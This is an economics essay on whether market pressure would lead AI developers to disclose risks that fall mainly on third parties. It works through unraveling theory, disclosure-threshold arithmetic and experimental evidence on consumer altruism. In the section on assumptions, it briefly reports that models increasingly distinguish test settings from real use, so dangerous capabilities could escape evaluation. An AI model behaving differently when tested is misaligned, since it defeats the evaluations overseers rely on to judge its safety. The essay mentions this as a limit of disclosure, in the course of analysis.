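# Whether customers reward disclosure of AI risks that fall mainly on third parties

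## Why sellers are expected to disclose bad news about their products

Companies that develop AI models test them before release, so they know things their customers do not, such as how often a model gives wrong answers, how easily a stranger can trick it into leaking private data, and how much it would help somebody planning a cyberattack. Laws require sellers to disclose some of what they know, but economists have argued since about 1980 that sellers will disclose a great deal without any law, including bad news, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet. Applied to AI, this argument implies that customers alone could push developers to be open about their models' dangers. But the economists had in mind buyers who would themselves suffer from a bad product, whereas many of the gravest AI risks fall mainly on people other than the customer.

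### The unraveling argument

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what is now known as the lemons problem. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not. If owners can't prove their cars' quality, good and bad cars sell at the same price, and an owner whose car is worth more than that keeps it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what happens when the seller can prove what he says. One of his examples is a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that the box holds between zero and 100 apples. They know that the seller has counted them, and they can count them after the sale, so he cannot get away with a lie, but he can still be vague. If he says that the box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would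 have said "at least seven" and got more money. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them. Buyers take every statement to mean the worst thing it could truthfully mean, so the seller does best to give the exact number.

Grossman assumed conditions that should favour concealment. His seller has no competitors and no reputation to protect, because he will never deal again with the buyer or with anyone the buyer talks to. Grossman also ruled out lying, because he wanted to know what a mandatory disclosure law would add to a law against fraud. He concluded that it adds nothing useful when disclosure is free. He told readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution", because the theorem fails once disclosure costs something.

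Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result from a game between a buyer and a salesman on commission. The salesman can show or hide each piece of data he has about the product, but he cannot falsify any. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and the salesman hides nothing that matters to the purchase.

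In *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*, a survey of the field, Dranove and Jin (2010) explain that the best firm discloses to stand apart, the second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm is silent. Economists call this process unraveling, a word Dranove and Jin trace to a 1978 paper by Viscusi about labour markets.

### Five AI products

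For example, five AI assistants might do the same work equally well but differ in the loss a customer should expect from using them, through wrong answers she acts on or files that leak: $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it for free. The customer knows the five figures but not which product has which. She would pay $200 for an assistant that never harmed her, so she pays $200 minus whatever loss she expects.

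At first no developer discloses, so she prices every product using the average loss of $50, and each sells for $150. The developer of the harmless assistant can charge $200 by proving that its product causes no loss. Once it does, the average loss among the other four products is $62.50, and their price drops to $137.50. The developer of the product with a $25 loss now gains more from disclosing than before, so it discloses too.

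| Expected losses of the products still silent | Average loss | Price of a silent product | Next to disclose | Price after disclosing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $25, $50, $75, $100 | $50 | $150 | the $0 product | $200 | $50 |
| $25, $50, $75, $100 | $62.50 | $137.50 | the $25 product | $175 | $37.50 |
| $50, $75, $100 | $75 | $125 | the $50 product | $150 | $25 |
| $75, $100 | $87.50 | $112.50 | the $75 product | $125 | $12.50 |
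| $100 | $100 | $100 | nobody | $100 | $0 |

The developer of the $100 product gets $100 whether or not it discloses, because the customer can work out from its silence which product it is selling.

The rounds are a teaching device. Grossman's buyers go straight to the last row, without any experience of the seller, by asking who would find it worthwhile to say nothing. The process cannot stop earlier because the price of silence is an average over the silent products, and as long as those products differ, at least one of them is better than their average. Milgrom's proof puts this in general form. Write θ for quality, x for what the salesman knows and r(x) for what he reports. He could always show everything, so any report he prefers must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full facts would:

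E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

However, a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same mean, E[θ]. Since her estimate is never too low and is right on average, it can never be too high either, and the two sides must be equal. The buyer therefore ends up knowing everything that bears on her decision.

The gains in the last column of the table shrink from top to bottom, so a cost of disclosing would deter sellers of the more dangerous products first.

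### What the argument takes for granted

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and warn that they are often strong. For AI, these premises matter most:

- Buyers know that the seller has the information. The apple seller has counted his apples. If some developers have never run a given test, a developer with bad results can pass for one of them. Even a diligent developer may be in the dark: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more often tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape testing.
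- The information is verifiable, which means that a seller can withhold it but cannot falsify it, because buyers or auditors can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom assumed something stronger still, that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- Disclosure is cheap. Apart from how buyers react to the content, the seller loses next to nothing by publishing it.
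- Buyers understand what they read and distrust silence. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, people with private information withheld the less favourable part of it, which is already a departure from the theory.
- Buyers care about the content, and all in the same direction. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed that when customers' tastes differ, a firm may conceal its quality even if disclosure is free and the quality is high. Better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, and the competition that follows eats the profit.

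Milgrom relaxed the assumption that buyers can absorb everything by supposing that the salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k of them. The salesman then shows the k most favourable pieces. The buyer sceptically assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw, but she no longer learns everything. This version seems to fit a customer facing a long technical document about an AI model better than the original does.

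A buyer who knows which facts matter can ask for them, and a seller's refusal to answer suggests bad news. Grossman wrote in a footnote that a disclosure law appears to help when a product's characteristics are so vague that the buyer has no idea what to ask. This fits AI fairly well, because someone choosing a writing assistant may never think to ask whether the model behind it could help a novice make a pathogen.

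Dranove and Jin describe a further exception, the cigarette industry. All cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others, because the news would have lowered demand for every brand. The five-product example rules this out because it assumes the customer knows the range of losses from the start. Most AI customers do not know that range, so a developer that reports a danger in its own model may frighten them about AI in general.

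### Who bears the loss

Whether buyers care about what a seller hides depends a good deal on who gets hurt, so an analysis of purchase decisions should sort AI risks by victim rather than by cause. Bengio and colleagues sort them by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Their malfunctions category includes both unreliable answers, which mostly hurt the person who asked, and loss of human control over AI, which could hurt everybody. Sorting by victim gives three classes.

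Own risk is the expected loss to the customer who buys the product. For example, an AI assistant might give a firm a wrong figure that the firm acts on, or leak the firm's files. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of risk. Participants could delegate decisions to a system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them bad. When participants saw how accurate each system was, they avoided the bad ones at high rates. But even participants who saw both quality scores delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating them all. Because the researchers decided what to reveal, the experiment cannot show whether sellers would have volunteered this information, but it does show that people use it when they bear the loss from a bad choice.

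Third-party risk is the expected loss that falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product, which economists call an external cost. For instance, somebody might use a model to break into the computers of a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, including by state-linked groups.

Shared risks, such as the risk of an engineered pandemic, fall on customers along with everyone else, but one customer's purchase hardly changes them. A customer therefore has good reason to fear such a catastrophe but almost no selfish reason to let it guide what she buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales of a model to 100 million customers create a risk that costs each of them $1,000 in expectation, and that the risk grows in proportion to sales. A customer who decides not to buy lowers her own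 expected loss by $1,000 divided by 100 million, or a thousandth of a cent.

One failure can belong to more than one class. A coding assistant that leaves a security hole in a shop's payment system hurts both the shop that bought it and the shoppers whose card numbers thieves steal. If a firm's AI agent attacks an outsider, the firm may end up in court, which turns part of a third-party risk into own risk.

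### What a system card contains

AI developers make many of their safety disclosures in a document they publish with a new model. *Model cards*, which describe a single machine-learning model, were proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the *system card*, on the reasoning that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product. Developers now use either name for the document in which they report a model's safety tests and results.

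Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate AI research, and whether it might act against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) also covers honesty and the wellbeing of users. So one document contains both facts that a selfish customer would want, such as how honest the model is with her, and facts that matter mainly to other people.

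Disclosure practice varies a lot. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five leading developers and found that OpenAI's, for GPT-5, had the most extensive safety evaluations, with biological and cybersecurity tests and attempts by several outside organisations to provoke bad behaviour. Safety documentation was much less thorough across a sample of 100 model cards, where technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards but safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections for models anyone can download frequently rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model or what went wrong. The amount of safety vocabulary depended more on which company made the model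 than on the model's popularity.

If customers interpret silence the way Grossman's apple buyers do, developers should lose money by leaving these gaps, yet the gaps are common. Part of the explanation may be innocent, since some developers have probably never run the missing tests, and suspicious customers can't pay less for a free download. But we would also expect these gaps if customers did not care much about the missing sections.

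### When the loss falls on strangers

Now suppose the expected losses from the five assistants still range from $0 to $100 but fall on strangers instead of the customer. A customer who gives no weight to strangers will pay $200 for any of the five. The developer of the harmless assistant therefore gains nothing by proving that it is harmless. The developer of the worst one can stay silent without losing anything, even if the customer understands what the silence means.

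Grossman's substitute for disclosure, a warranty, has the same problem. A seller who cannot prove quality can offer one, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. But this warranty compensates the buyer, and buyers have no selfish reason to insist on one that compensates other people.

In most markets, economists can assume that buyers care about hidden dangers, because buyers want to protect themselves. Customers lack that motive when the risk falls on third parties, unless they bear some of the loss themselves. When the risk is shared, protecting themselves is worth only a fraction of a cent to them. Pressure from customers must then come from concern for other people, or from arrangements that make customers pay for part of the harm. The question is whether these are strong enough to make AI developers disclose risks they would rather keep private.

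## How much buyers must care about others before silence is punished

Customers punish a developer's silence about dangers to strangers only if they care about those strangers. If they minded strangers' losses as much as their own, they would treat silence the way Grossman's apple buyers do. Most people presumably care somewhat, and whether that is enough to make a developer disclose depends on what it loses by disclosing.

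Suppose that an AI product is worth v dollars to a buyer before she thinks about risk. She expects to lose s dollars herself, through wrong answers, leaks and the like, and each unit sold causes h dollars of expected harm to other people. Let α (alpha) be her weight on others' harm, meaning the number of dollars she would give up to spare other people one dollar of expected harm. If she knows h, she will pay

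v − s − αh.

A buyer with α = 0 is completely selfish, and a buyer with α = 1 treats a stranger's loss as her own. Everybody knows v and s, but only the seller knows h. The seller can prove h at a cost of c dollars per unit sold, which covers legal exposure, bad press, help to rivals and the work of disclosing. Some of these costs are lump sums, so c depends on sales. If disclosure costs a developer with ten million customers $50 million in total, c is $5.

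### The disclosure threshold

A seller that discloses ends up with v − s − αh − c on each unit. If it stays silent, buyers assume that its product does the average harm of all the silent products, written E[h | silent], and they pay v − s − αE[h | silent]. When we compare the two, v and s cancel out, and the seller discloses only if

α(E[h | silent] − h) ≥ c.

The bracket measures how much buyers overestimate the danger of a product whose seller stays silent. Correcting their mistake raises the price by only α times that amount, and the increase has to cover c.

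To get numbers, let h be spread evenly between $0 and $100 across sellers. The least harmful sellers gain most from disclosing, so there is some cut-off t, with sellers below it disclosing and sellers above it silent. The silent products then do (t + 100)/2 dollars of harm on average. A seller exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, which gives

α((t + 100)/2 − t) = c, and therefore t = 100 − 2c/α.

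If c is $5 and buyers care about strangers as much as themselves (α = 1), t is $90, so 90% of sellers disclose. If α is 0.2, half of them do. If α is 0.1, none do, apart from a perfectly harmless seller, which would break even by disclosing.

| Weight on others' harm (α) | Share disclosing if c = $1 | Share disclosing if c = $5 | Share disclosing if c = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 60% |
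| 0.5 | 96% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 50% | none |
| 0.1 | 80% | none | none |
| 0.05 | 60% | none | none |

The effect of the cost, c, and buyers' concern for others, α, on disclosure depends only on the ratio of c to α. If buyers care a tenth as much, the effect on disclosure is the same as if the cost were ten times as high.

When disclosure is free, t is $100 for any α above zero, so every seller discloses. Buyers with an α of 0.001 would pay only ten cents more for a harmless product than for the worst one, but that is enough for a seller that loses nothing by disclosing. So the unraveling argument can hold even if buyers are almost indifferent to strangers, as long as disclosure is free and every buyer cares at least slightly.

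If disclosure costs money, sellers can all stay silent even though buyers care about harm to others. With α at 0.1 and c at $5, buyers would pay $10 less for the most harmful product than for a harmless one. They also punish silence by paying $5 less for every silent product (a tenth of the average harm of $50). But a harmless seller would have to spend $5 on disclosure to get that $5 back. In general, no seller gains by disclosing once α times the average harm is no more than c. An industry's silence therefore doesn't show that its customers don't care at all.

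The sellers that stay silent are the ones outsiders would most like to hear from. With α at 0.2 and c at $5, every product that does more than $50 of harm is silent, and all of these products sell for $15 less than a proven harmless one. A developer whose model does $100 of harm could cut that to $60 and still not profit from the improvement, because disclosing it would cost more than it would add to the price. A developer below the cut-off can charge more for a safer product, but only 20 cents more for each dollar of harm it prevents. Even complete disclosure would therefore leave developers with too little reason to reduce harm.

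A developer might disclose dangers to strangers because it wants to disclose its results on risks to buyers and publishes everything together. If it had to publish all its results or none, it would compare the combined gain, (E[s | silent] − s) + α(E[h | silent] − h), with the cost. This drops the assumption that buyers already know s. A developer whose model rarely gives wrong answers could then publish its weapons tests in order to show buyers the low error rate. But the market doesn't force developers to publish both. A developer can report how often its model makes mistakes and omit the weapons tests, and the original condition then applies to the omitted tests.

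### What economists found about costly disclosure

The threshold is an old result. Dranove and Jin credit Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) with showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. Verrecchia (1983) found a similar threshold for companies deciding what to tell investors. The formula above applies this reasoning to a case where only a fraction α of the quality difference matters to buyers.

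Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises two of Verrecchia's findings. The quality a company needs before it will disclose rises with the cost of disclosure, and it falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the company more damage. The second finding suggests that companies are less likely to disclose the results of AI safety tests, which are often imprecise. If buyers only half trust a test result, they might adjust their estimate of the harm only half as much. For the seller, this is as bad as halving α. If c is $5 and α starts at 0.2, halving α cuts disclosure from 50% to zero.

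Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, and that the government should subsidise sellers who stay silent. He warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot lie. The result is unlikely to carry over to third-party risk, because outsiders who learn of a danger can sometimes protect themselves, and no buyer pays the developer for that benefit. In addition, part of an AI developer's disclosure cost is legal exposure, and damages paid to victims transfer money rather than use up society's resources.

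The formula also assumes that the seller collects everything buyers are willing to pay, but a seller with competitors collects less. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) found that a cartel, in which two sellers act as one, always discloses more on average than two competing sellers. They had expected the opposite, because a competitor ignores the losses that its disclosure inflicts on its rival. But when a competing seller of borderline quality discloses, it can raise its price by less than the cartel's average increase, and it doesn't win enough customers to make up the difference. Competition between AI developers could therefore push disclosure below the figures in the table.

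### When only some buyers care

So far every buyer has had the same α. In reality some customers probably care a lot about strangers and others not at all.

Suppose the product is worth $200 to every buyer after she subtracts her own risk. One buyer in ten has an α of 1, and the rest have an α of 0. The seller charges everyone the same price and spends almost nothing to serve an extra customer. Disclosure costs $5 per potential customer.

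A silent seller would have to cut its price a lot to keep the concerned buyers, because they suspect it of hiding a lot of harm. It earns more by charging $200 and losing them, which brings in an average of $180 per potential customer. A seller that discloses a harm of $10 can charge $190 and keep everybody, which leaves $185 after the cost of disclosing, $5 more than it would earn by staying silent. With a harm of $15, disclosure and silence earn the same, and with anything worse, silence earns more. So only 15% of sellers disclose, compared with 90% when every buyer had an α of 1.

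If disclosure is free and all buyers have an α of 0.1, every seller discloses. In the mixed market the average α is also 0.1, but sellers whose products cause more than $20 of harm don't disclose, because whether or not they disclose, they would rather lose the concerned buyers than cut the price for everyone. The rule that any positive concern is enough when disclosure is free therefore holds only if nearly every buyer has some. If disclosure costs $5, the mixed market produces a little disclosure and a uniform α of 0.1 produces none, because a very safe developer can gain more from a few strongly concerned customers than from faint concern shared by everyone.

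In this example, a silent seller can lose at most the revenue it gets from concerned buyers, which is $20 per potential customer, no matter how dangerous its product is. It would lose even less if it could charge concerned buyers a separate, lower price.

*Selling to Socially Responsible Consumers* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2003) models companies that compete for concerned customers by contributing to a public good with each sale. How much of the good they provide depends on how they compete in the ordinary market for their product. *Retailing Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) finds that such companies provide exactly as much of the public good as people would in the standard economic model of voluntary contributions. That is usually too little, because each contributor hopes that others will pay. In such a market, concerned customers can buy a responsible version at a higher price while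 everyone else buys the ordinary one.

A software developer can serve more of the indifferent customers than a factory can. A factory has limited output, and when it sells out, some people who don't care how it treats its neighbours will have to buy from a cleaner competitor. A software developer can copy its product for almost nothing, so a single developer with a dangerous model could supply every indifferent customer in the world. AI needs computing power for each answer, which limits this somewhat. But a developer that is short of computing power has customers waiting, so if a concerned customer leaves, it can serve a waiting customer instead and lose nothing.

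### What one purchase does to a shared risk

A shared risk threatens the buyer too, so even buyers who care little about others might punish silence out of fear for themselves. People would pay a lot to escape a catastrophe if they could buy their way out. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

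Jones offers this as a case for spending by society as a whole. In his main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. These figures assume no concern for future generations, so even a selfish society should be willing to spend heavily.

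But a selfish customer is in a different position from a selfish society. In Jones's model, the risk falls as total spending rises, and a single "representative agent" chooses how much the whole population spends. A customer choosing between two AI assistants decides only for herself.

Suppose total demand for a developer's products raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and one buyer accounts for a billionth of that demand. If her purchase adds risk in proportion to its size and she values her life at $10 million, the reduction in her own risk from refusing to buy is worth a hundredth of a cent to her.

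The same refusal also protects everyone else. A buyer who counted all 8 billion lives equally, at $10 million each, would value that protection at about $800,000, so she would refuse the product even if it were free. Even with an α of 0.0001, she would want an $80 discount, which is large for software.

Even slight altruism could therefore, in principle, do a great deal about shared risks, but only if it grows with the number of people in danger. Someone who would give up the same $10 to prevent a disaster whether it threatened a thousand people or 8 billion doesn't have a constant α. The $800,000 also depends heavily on the invented percentage point and on applying an American value of life to the whole world. If each were ten times too high, the figure would fall to $8,000, still far more than most people pay for an AI assistant.

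### Customers who are easy to replace

The weakest part of the arithmetic may be the assumption that one purchase matters in proportion to its size. When a concerned customer leaves, the developer can lower its price slightly or advertise more to replace her with customers from its rivals. If each departure reduces total sales by only a tenth of one customer's purchases, the $800,000 becomes $80,000. She will probably also switch to another developer. If that developer's model is nearly as dangerous, her switch reduces the danger only by the small difference between the two models.

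The gravest risk might come from building a more powerful model, and customers don't always fund that work. Investors can pay for the training years before the model earns anything, based on what they expect it to earn. In that case, a customer who cancels today affects the decision to build the model only if the lost sale lowers those expectations.

One reasonable reply is that big decisions depend on many small purchases, and investors may refuse to pay for the next model if sales fall below some threshold. A single customer is very unlikely to push sales below it, but if she does, she prevents the whole risk and not just her share. When nobody knows where the threshold is, the small chance and the large effect can roughly cancel, and the original arithmetic holds on average. This reply fails if investors have so much money and confidence that no plausible loss of customers would stop them.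 The effect of a purchase therefore depends on how close the developer is to running short of money, which outsiders usually can't tell.

People also differ in why they refuse to buy, which affects how much it matters whether another customer would take their place. Those who refuse in order to protect strangers have little reason to go without a useful product if someone else would buy it instead. Others don't want to pay for something they consider wrong, and would refuse even if it changed nothing.

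Customers who don't consider whether their boycott works can put more pressure on developers than customers who do. For example, when α is 0.5, c is $5, and replacement cancels nine-tenths of the effect of leaving, buyers who want results behave as if α were 0.05, and no seller discloses. If buyers instead want to avoid complicity, α stays at 0.5 and 80% of sellers disclose.

A buyer who wants clean hands may not care how large the harm is, though, which weakens the incentive to disclose. Suppose she will pay $10 less for any product that endangers strangers, whether the expected harm is $20 or $90. A seller whose product is harmless has a reason to prove it, but a seller whose product does $20 of expected harm gains nothing by showing that it is safer than one that does $90, so disclosure stops with the harmless seller. Some buyers may even feel that their hands are clean as long as nobody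 has told them about the harm, so they would not want to hear about it.

### Leaving the company or voting in it

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares exit (boycotting a company or selling its shares) with voice (shareholder votes and other engagement). It assumes that companies can pay to avoid harming others and that people give some weight to those harmed. If most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voice leads companies to do what is best for society. Exit achieves this only if everyone is significantly responsible. When most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, but neither generally produces the best outcome for society.

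An example with invented numbers shows why shareholders who care only a little about others may still vote to protect them. Suppose that a safety measure would cost an AI developer $50 million and spare outsiders $500 million of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $50. If she gives other people's gains and losses a weight of 0.001, the net gain of $450 million to everyone else counts as $450,000 to her, which far outweighs her own loss, so she votes in favour. Her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, but if it does, it will determine whether the whole measure is adopted. Since voting takes her almost no effort, she may as well vote as though hers will be the deciding vote.

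A customer who puts the same weight of 0.001 on harm to others has much less reason to act. If the developer has ten million customers, the $500 million of harm comes to $50 per customer. Sparing strangers $50 is worth five cents to her, so she will keep using the product if it is even slightly better than the alternatives. Selling shares is weak in a similar way to a boycott, because somebody who cares less can buy them.

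Customers of AI developers have no vote, so a developer can ignore their complaints and questions as long as they keep buying. The favourable result for voice therefore mainly supports putting pressure on companies through their owners. It also requires voting investors to hold diversified portfolios, so that none of them would lose much from a safety measure at one company. A founder with most of his fortune in one AI developer would have much more to lose when voting on such a measure.

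### The case for expecting a market failure

Writers on AI policy have usually applied this kind of argument to safety rather than disclosure. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from the standard view that markets reward safe products. But accidents also hurt people who didn't buy the product. Their example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm because the companies lose less from it than society does.

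Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that companies will not ignore a disaster so large that it also hits them or their customers, although they could still give it too little weight. A selfish customer would give it very little weight, because her single purchase barely changes the risk. The company has a stronger motive, because its own conduct can change the risk noticeably and a catastrophe could destroy it. However, Askell and colleagues point out that a company will probably neglect the most extreme risks if its losses are limited to what it can pay.

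In discussing market failures, Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. For example, when somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without her consent, the harm to her is not part of what it costs to develop the product. Harm that is hard to trace also weakens pressure from customers, because even a buyer who cares about strangers can't penalize a product if she doesn't know which one hurt them.

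*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, quotes one anonymous participant who described the problem as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The expert wrote that a developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but would not have to answer for the deaths if that AI drove humanity to extinction. This is one expert's opinion, not a finding of the study. The same expert observed that other developers' recklessness also endangers every developer's employees, which puts those employees in much the same position as customers facing a shared risk.

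Competition can make the problem worse. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company saves time by spending less on safety, and the others must do the same or fall behind. Bengio and colleagues also note that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Disclosure could also hurt a company more in a race, because a detailed report on what a model can do may help competitors catch up. But this argument applies only if being first is a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes do better by letting others go first and learning from their mistakes, and they present their analysis of the race as covering the more pessimistic scenarios.

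Developers may underinvest in safety even when the harm comes back to their customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice would damage the agencies' reputations, so they are willing to pay for a safer model. But the developer has to spend the money on safety before it negotiates its fees with the agencies, and they keep part of the benefit. As a result, the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

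Tsoy modeled investment in safety rather than disclosure, and he excluded catastrophic risks to focus on everyday errors. But the same bargaining problem would weaken the incentive to disclose. If a developer could keep only half of what its customers would pay to protect strangers, an α of 0.2 would have the same effect as an α of 0.1, and if disclosure cost $5, nobody would disclose.

These arguments all assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make that assumption as a kind of worst case but don't find it plausible, because companies consist of people, many of whom mind what their products do to others. In the formula, c is lower for a developer whose managers or staff dislike concealing a danger. If that dislike outweighs the lawsuits, bad press and help to rivals that disclosure brings, c is negative, and the developer will disclose even if its customers don't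 care about strangers at all.

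## Whether buyers pay to spare strangers: evidence from other markets

Economists have seldom measured α directly, but they have often observed people choosing between a cheap product that hurts strangers and a more expensive one that doesn't. Each choice puts a limit on α. If sparing a stranger a $10 loss costs $2 more, a buyer who pays the extra $2 has an α of at least 0.2, and one who refuses has a lower α.

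### Bystanders in laboratory markets

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) is the closest test. Participants acted as firms, consumers and bystanders in a small market for real money. Whenever a firm sold a cheaply made product, a bystander lost money. The firm could prevent this by producing at a higher cost.

In Switzerland the harmless product took nearly half the market and sold at a premium, so not every consumer was selfish. Prices fell when eight firms competed instead of six, but participants didn't treat the bystanders any worse. In China the harmful product had a larger share, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in tests outside a market. In both countries, people cared less about strangers as consumers than when they faced a comparable choice on their own.

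So α seems to depend on the setting as well as the person. An interview published by the University of Zurich describes later experiments in which participants discussed the products' harmful side effects before trading. The discussion raised the harmless product's share in both countries. In China, the share reached nearly 50%, about the same as in Switzerland without discussion. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in the laboratory and found that a larger share of richer consumers' purchases were responsible. If AI customers are similar, public argument about AI could raise α, and an estimate made today may become outdated.

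### What buyers gave up for a worker's wage

*Consumer Social Responsibility* (Pigors and Rockenbach, 2015) reports a market experiment with 492 participants in Cologne. Each firm had a manager, who set a price and a wage between 0 and 30 points, and a worker, who received the wage. The product was worth 30 points to a consumer, and participants could exchange 40 points for a euro. Some markets had one firm and one consumer, and others had two firms competing for two consumers. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds.

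The worker got the wage whether or not the product sold. A consumer who chose the more generous firm therefore did nothing for its worker in that round, although her choice might encourage managers to pay more later. AI customers are often in the same position, because the developer has already trained the model by the time they choose it.

Pigors and Rockenbach also varied what consumers knew about wages:

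| What consumers knew | Average wage with one firm | Average wage with two competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| The exact wage | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| The exact wage, if they asked for it | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Whether the firm had a fair-wage label | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| How satisfied the worker claimed to be | 7.0 | 6.1 |

With two firms, information about the exact wage nearly doubled workers' earnings. With one firm, the only statistically reliable difference from the first row was the drop when the firm could buy a label.

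The researchers estimated how a point of price and a point of wage affected a consumer's choice between two competing firms. Dividing the wage effect by the price effect gives something close to α. When consumers saw exact wages, an extra point of wage attracted them about 40% as much as an extra point of price put them off, so α was roughly 0.4. Among consumers who had looked up both wages, it was about 0.65. With a disclosure cost of $5 and harm spread between $0 and $100, as in the earlier examples, an α of 0.4 would lead 75% of sellers to disclose.

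I would be wrong to call this a typical α for real markets, and nobody should carry it over unadjusted.

Each firm had only two possible customers, who met the same managers for 30 rounds, so a manager would notice losing one. The sums were also small, since a point was worth 2.5 cents and the average participant in these markets took home less than €15.

The average also combines two kinds of purchase. When the two prices differed and consumers knew the wages, they bought from the cheaper firm 83% of the time. In the other 17% of cases, they paid 2.4 points more on average, nearly always to the firm with the higher wage. Wages in these cases differed by about 2.5 points, so these buyers valued a worker's points about as much as their own. Pigors and Rockenbach conclude that consumers first looked for a low price and chose by wage when prices were close.

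A firm could profit from paying higher wages as long as it didn't also charge higher prices. When consumers saw exact wages, a manager who paid more than the competitor at the same price earned 7.7 points more per round than if the two firms had been identical. A manager who both paid and charged more earned 6 points less.

Consumers facing a single firm could punish low wages only by going without the product, and they didn't. They did turn down about a fifth of all offers, but because the price was too high. When they could see wages, the offers they refused came with higher wages (8.9 points) than those they accepted (7.3). Pigors and Rockenbach cite a similar result from Güth and van Damme (1998), in which participants could reject a proposed division of money among themselves, the proposer and a bystander. Nobody rejected a proposal because the bystander's share was too small.

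The label did badly for a different reason, which was that it didn't show buyers how far a firm's wage exceeded the minimum. A firm could buy the label for one point if it paid a wage of at least four. Buyers preferred labelled firms, but a firm had little reason to pay more than four. In the competitive markets, 83% of managers with a label paid exactly four, and 63% of those without one paid nothing. A pass-or-fail safety mark for AI models could likewise give developers little reason to exceed its minimum standard.

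### Coffee with and without a label

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports experiments with real shoppers in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain in 2008 and 2009. The Fair Trade label certifies that farmers received a guaranteed minimum price and that nobody used forced or child labour. The researchers put it on the two best-selling bulk coffees and compared sales with those under an uninformative label, so that they could rule out the effect of an eye-catching sticker alone.

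The Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10% when prices stayed the same. The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive one held fairly steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase, as shoppers switched to cheap unlabelled coffee. Even at the higher price, the stores' revenue from the cheaper coffee would have fallen by about 24%. The fall in sales shows that many shoppers didn't care enough about farmers to pay 9% more, but it doesn't prove that they cared nothing, since some would presumably have abandoned any coffee whose price went up.

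The two coffees fit the earlier example of a market in which a few buyers care a lot and most hardly care. Fair Trade coffee had just over 3% of American retail coffee sales at the time. If an AI developer charged $200 and only 3% of its customers would leave over its silence about dangers to strangers, it would lose at most $6 per potential customer. Market share is an imperfect guide to how many people care, though, because some shops don't stock the product and some people who care don't like the taste.

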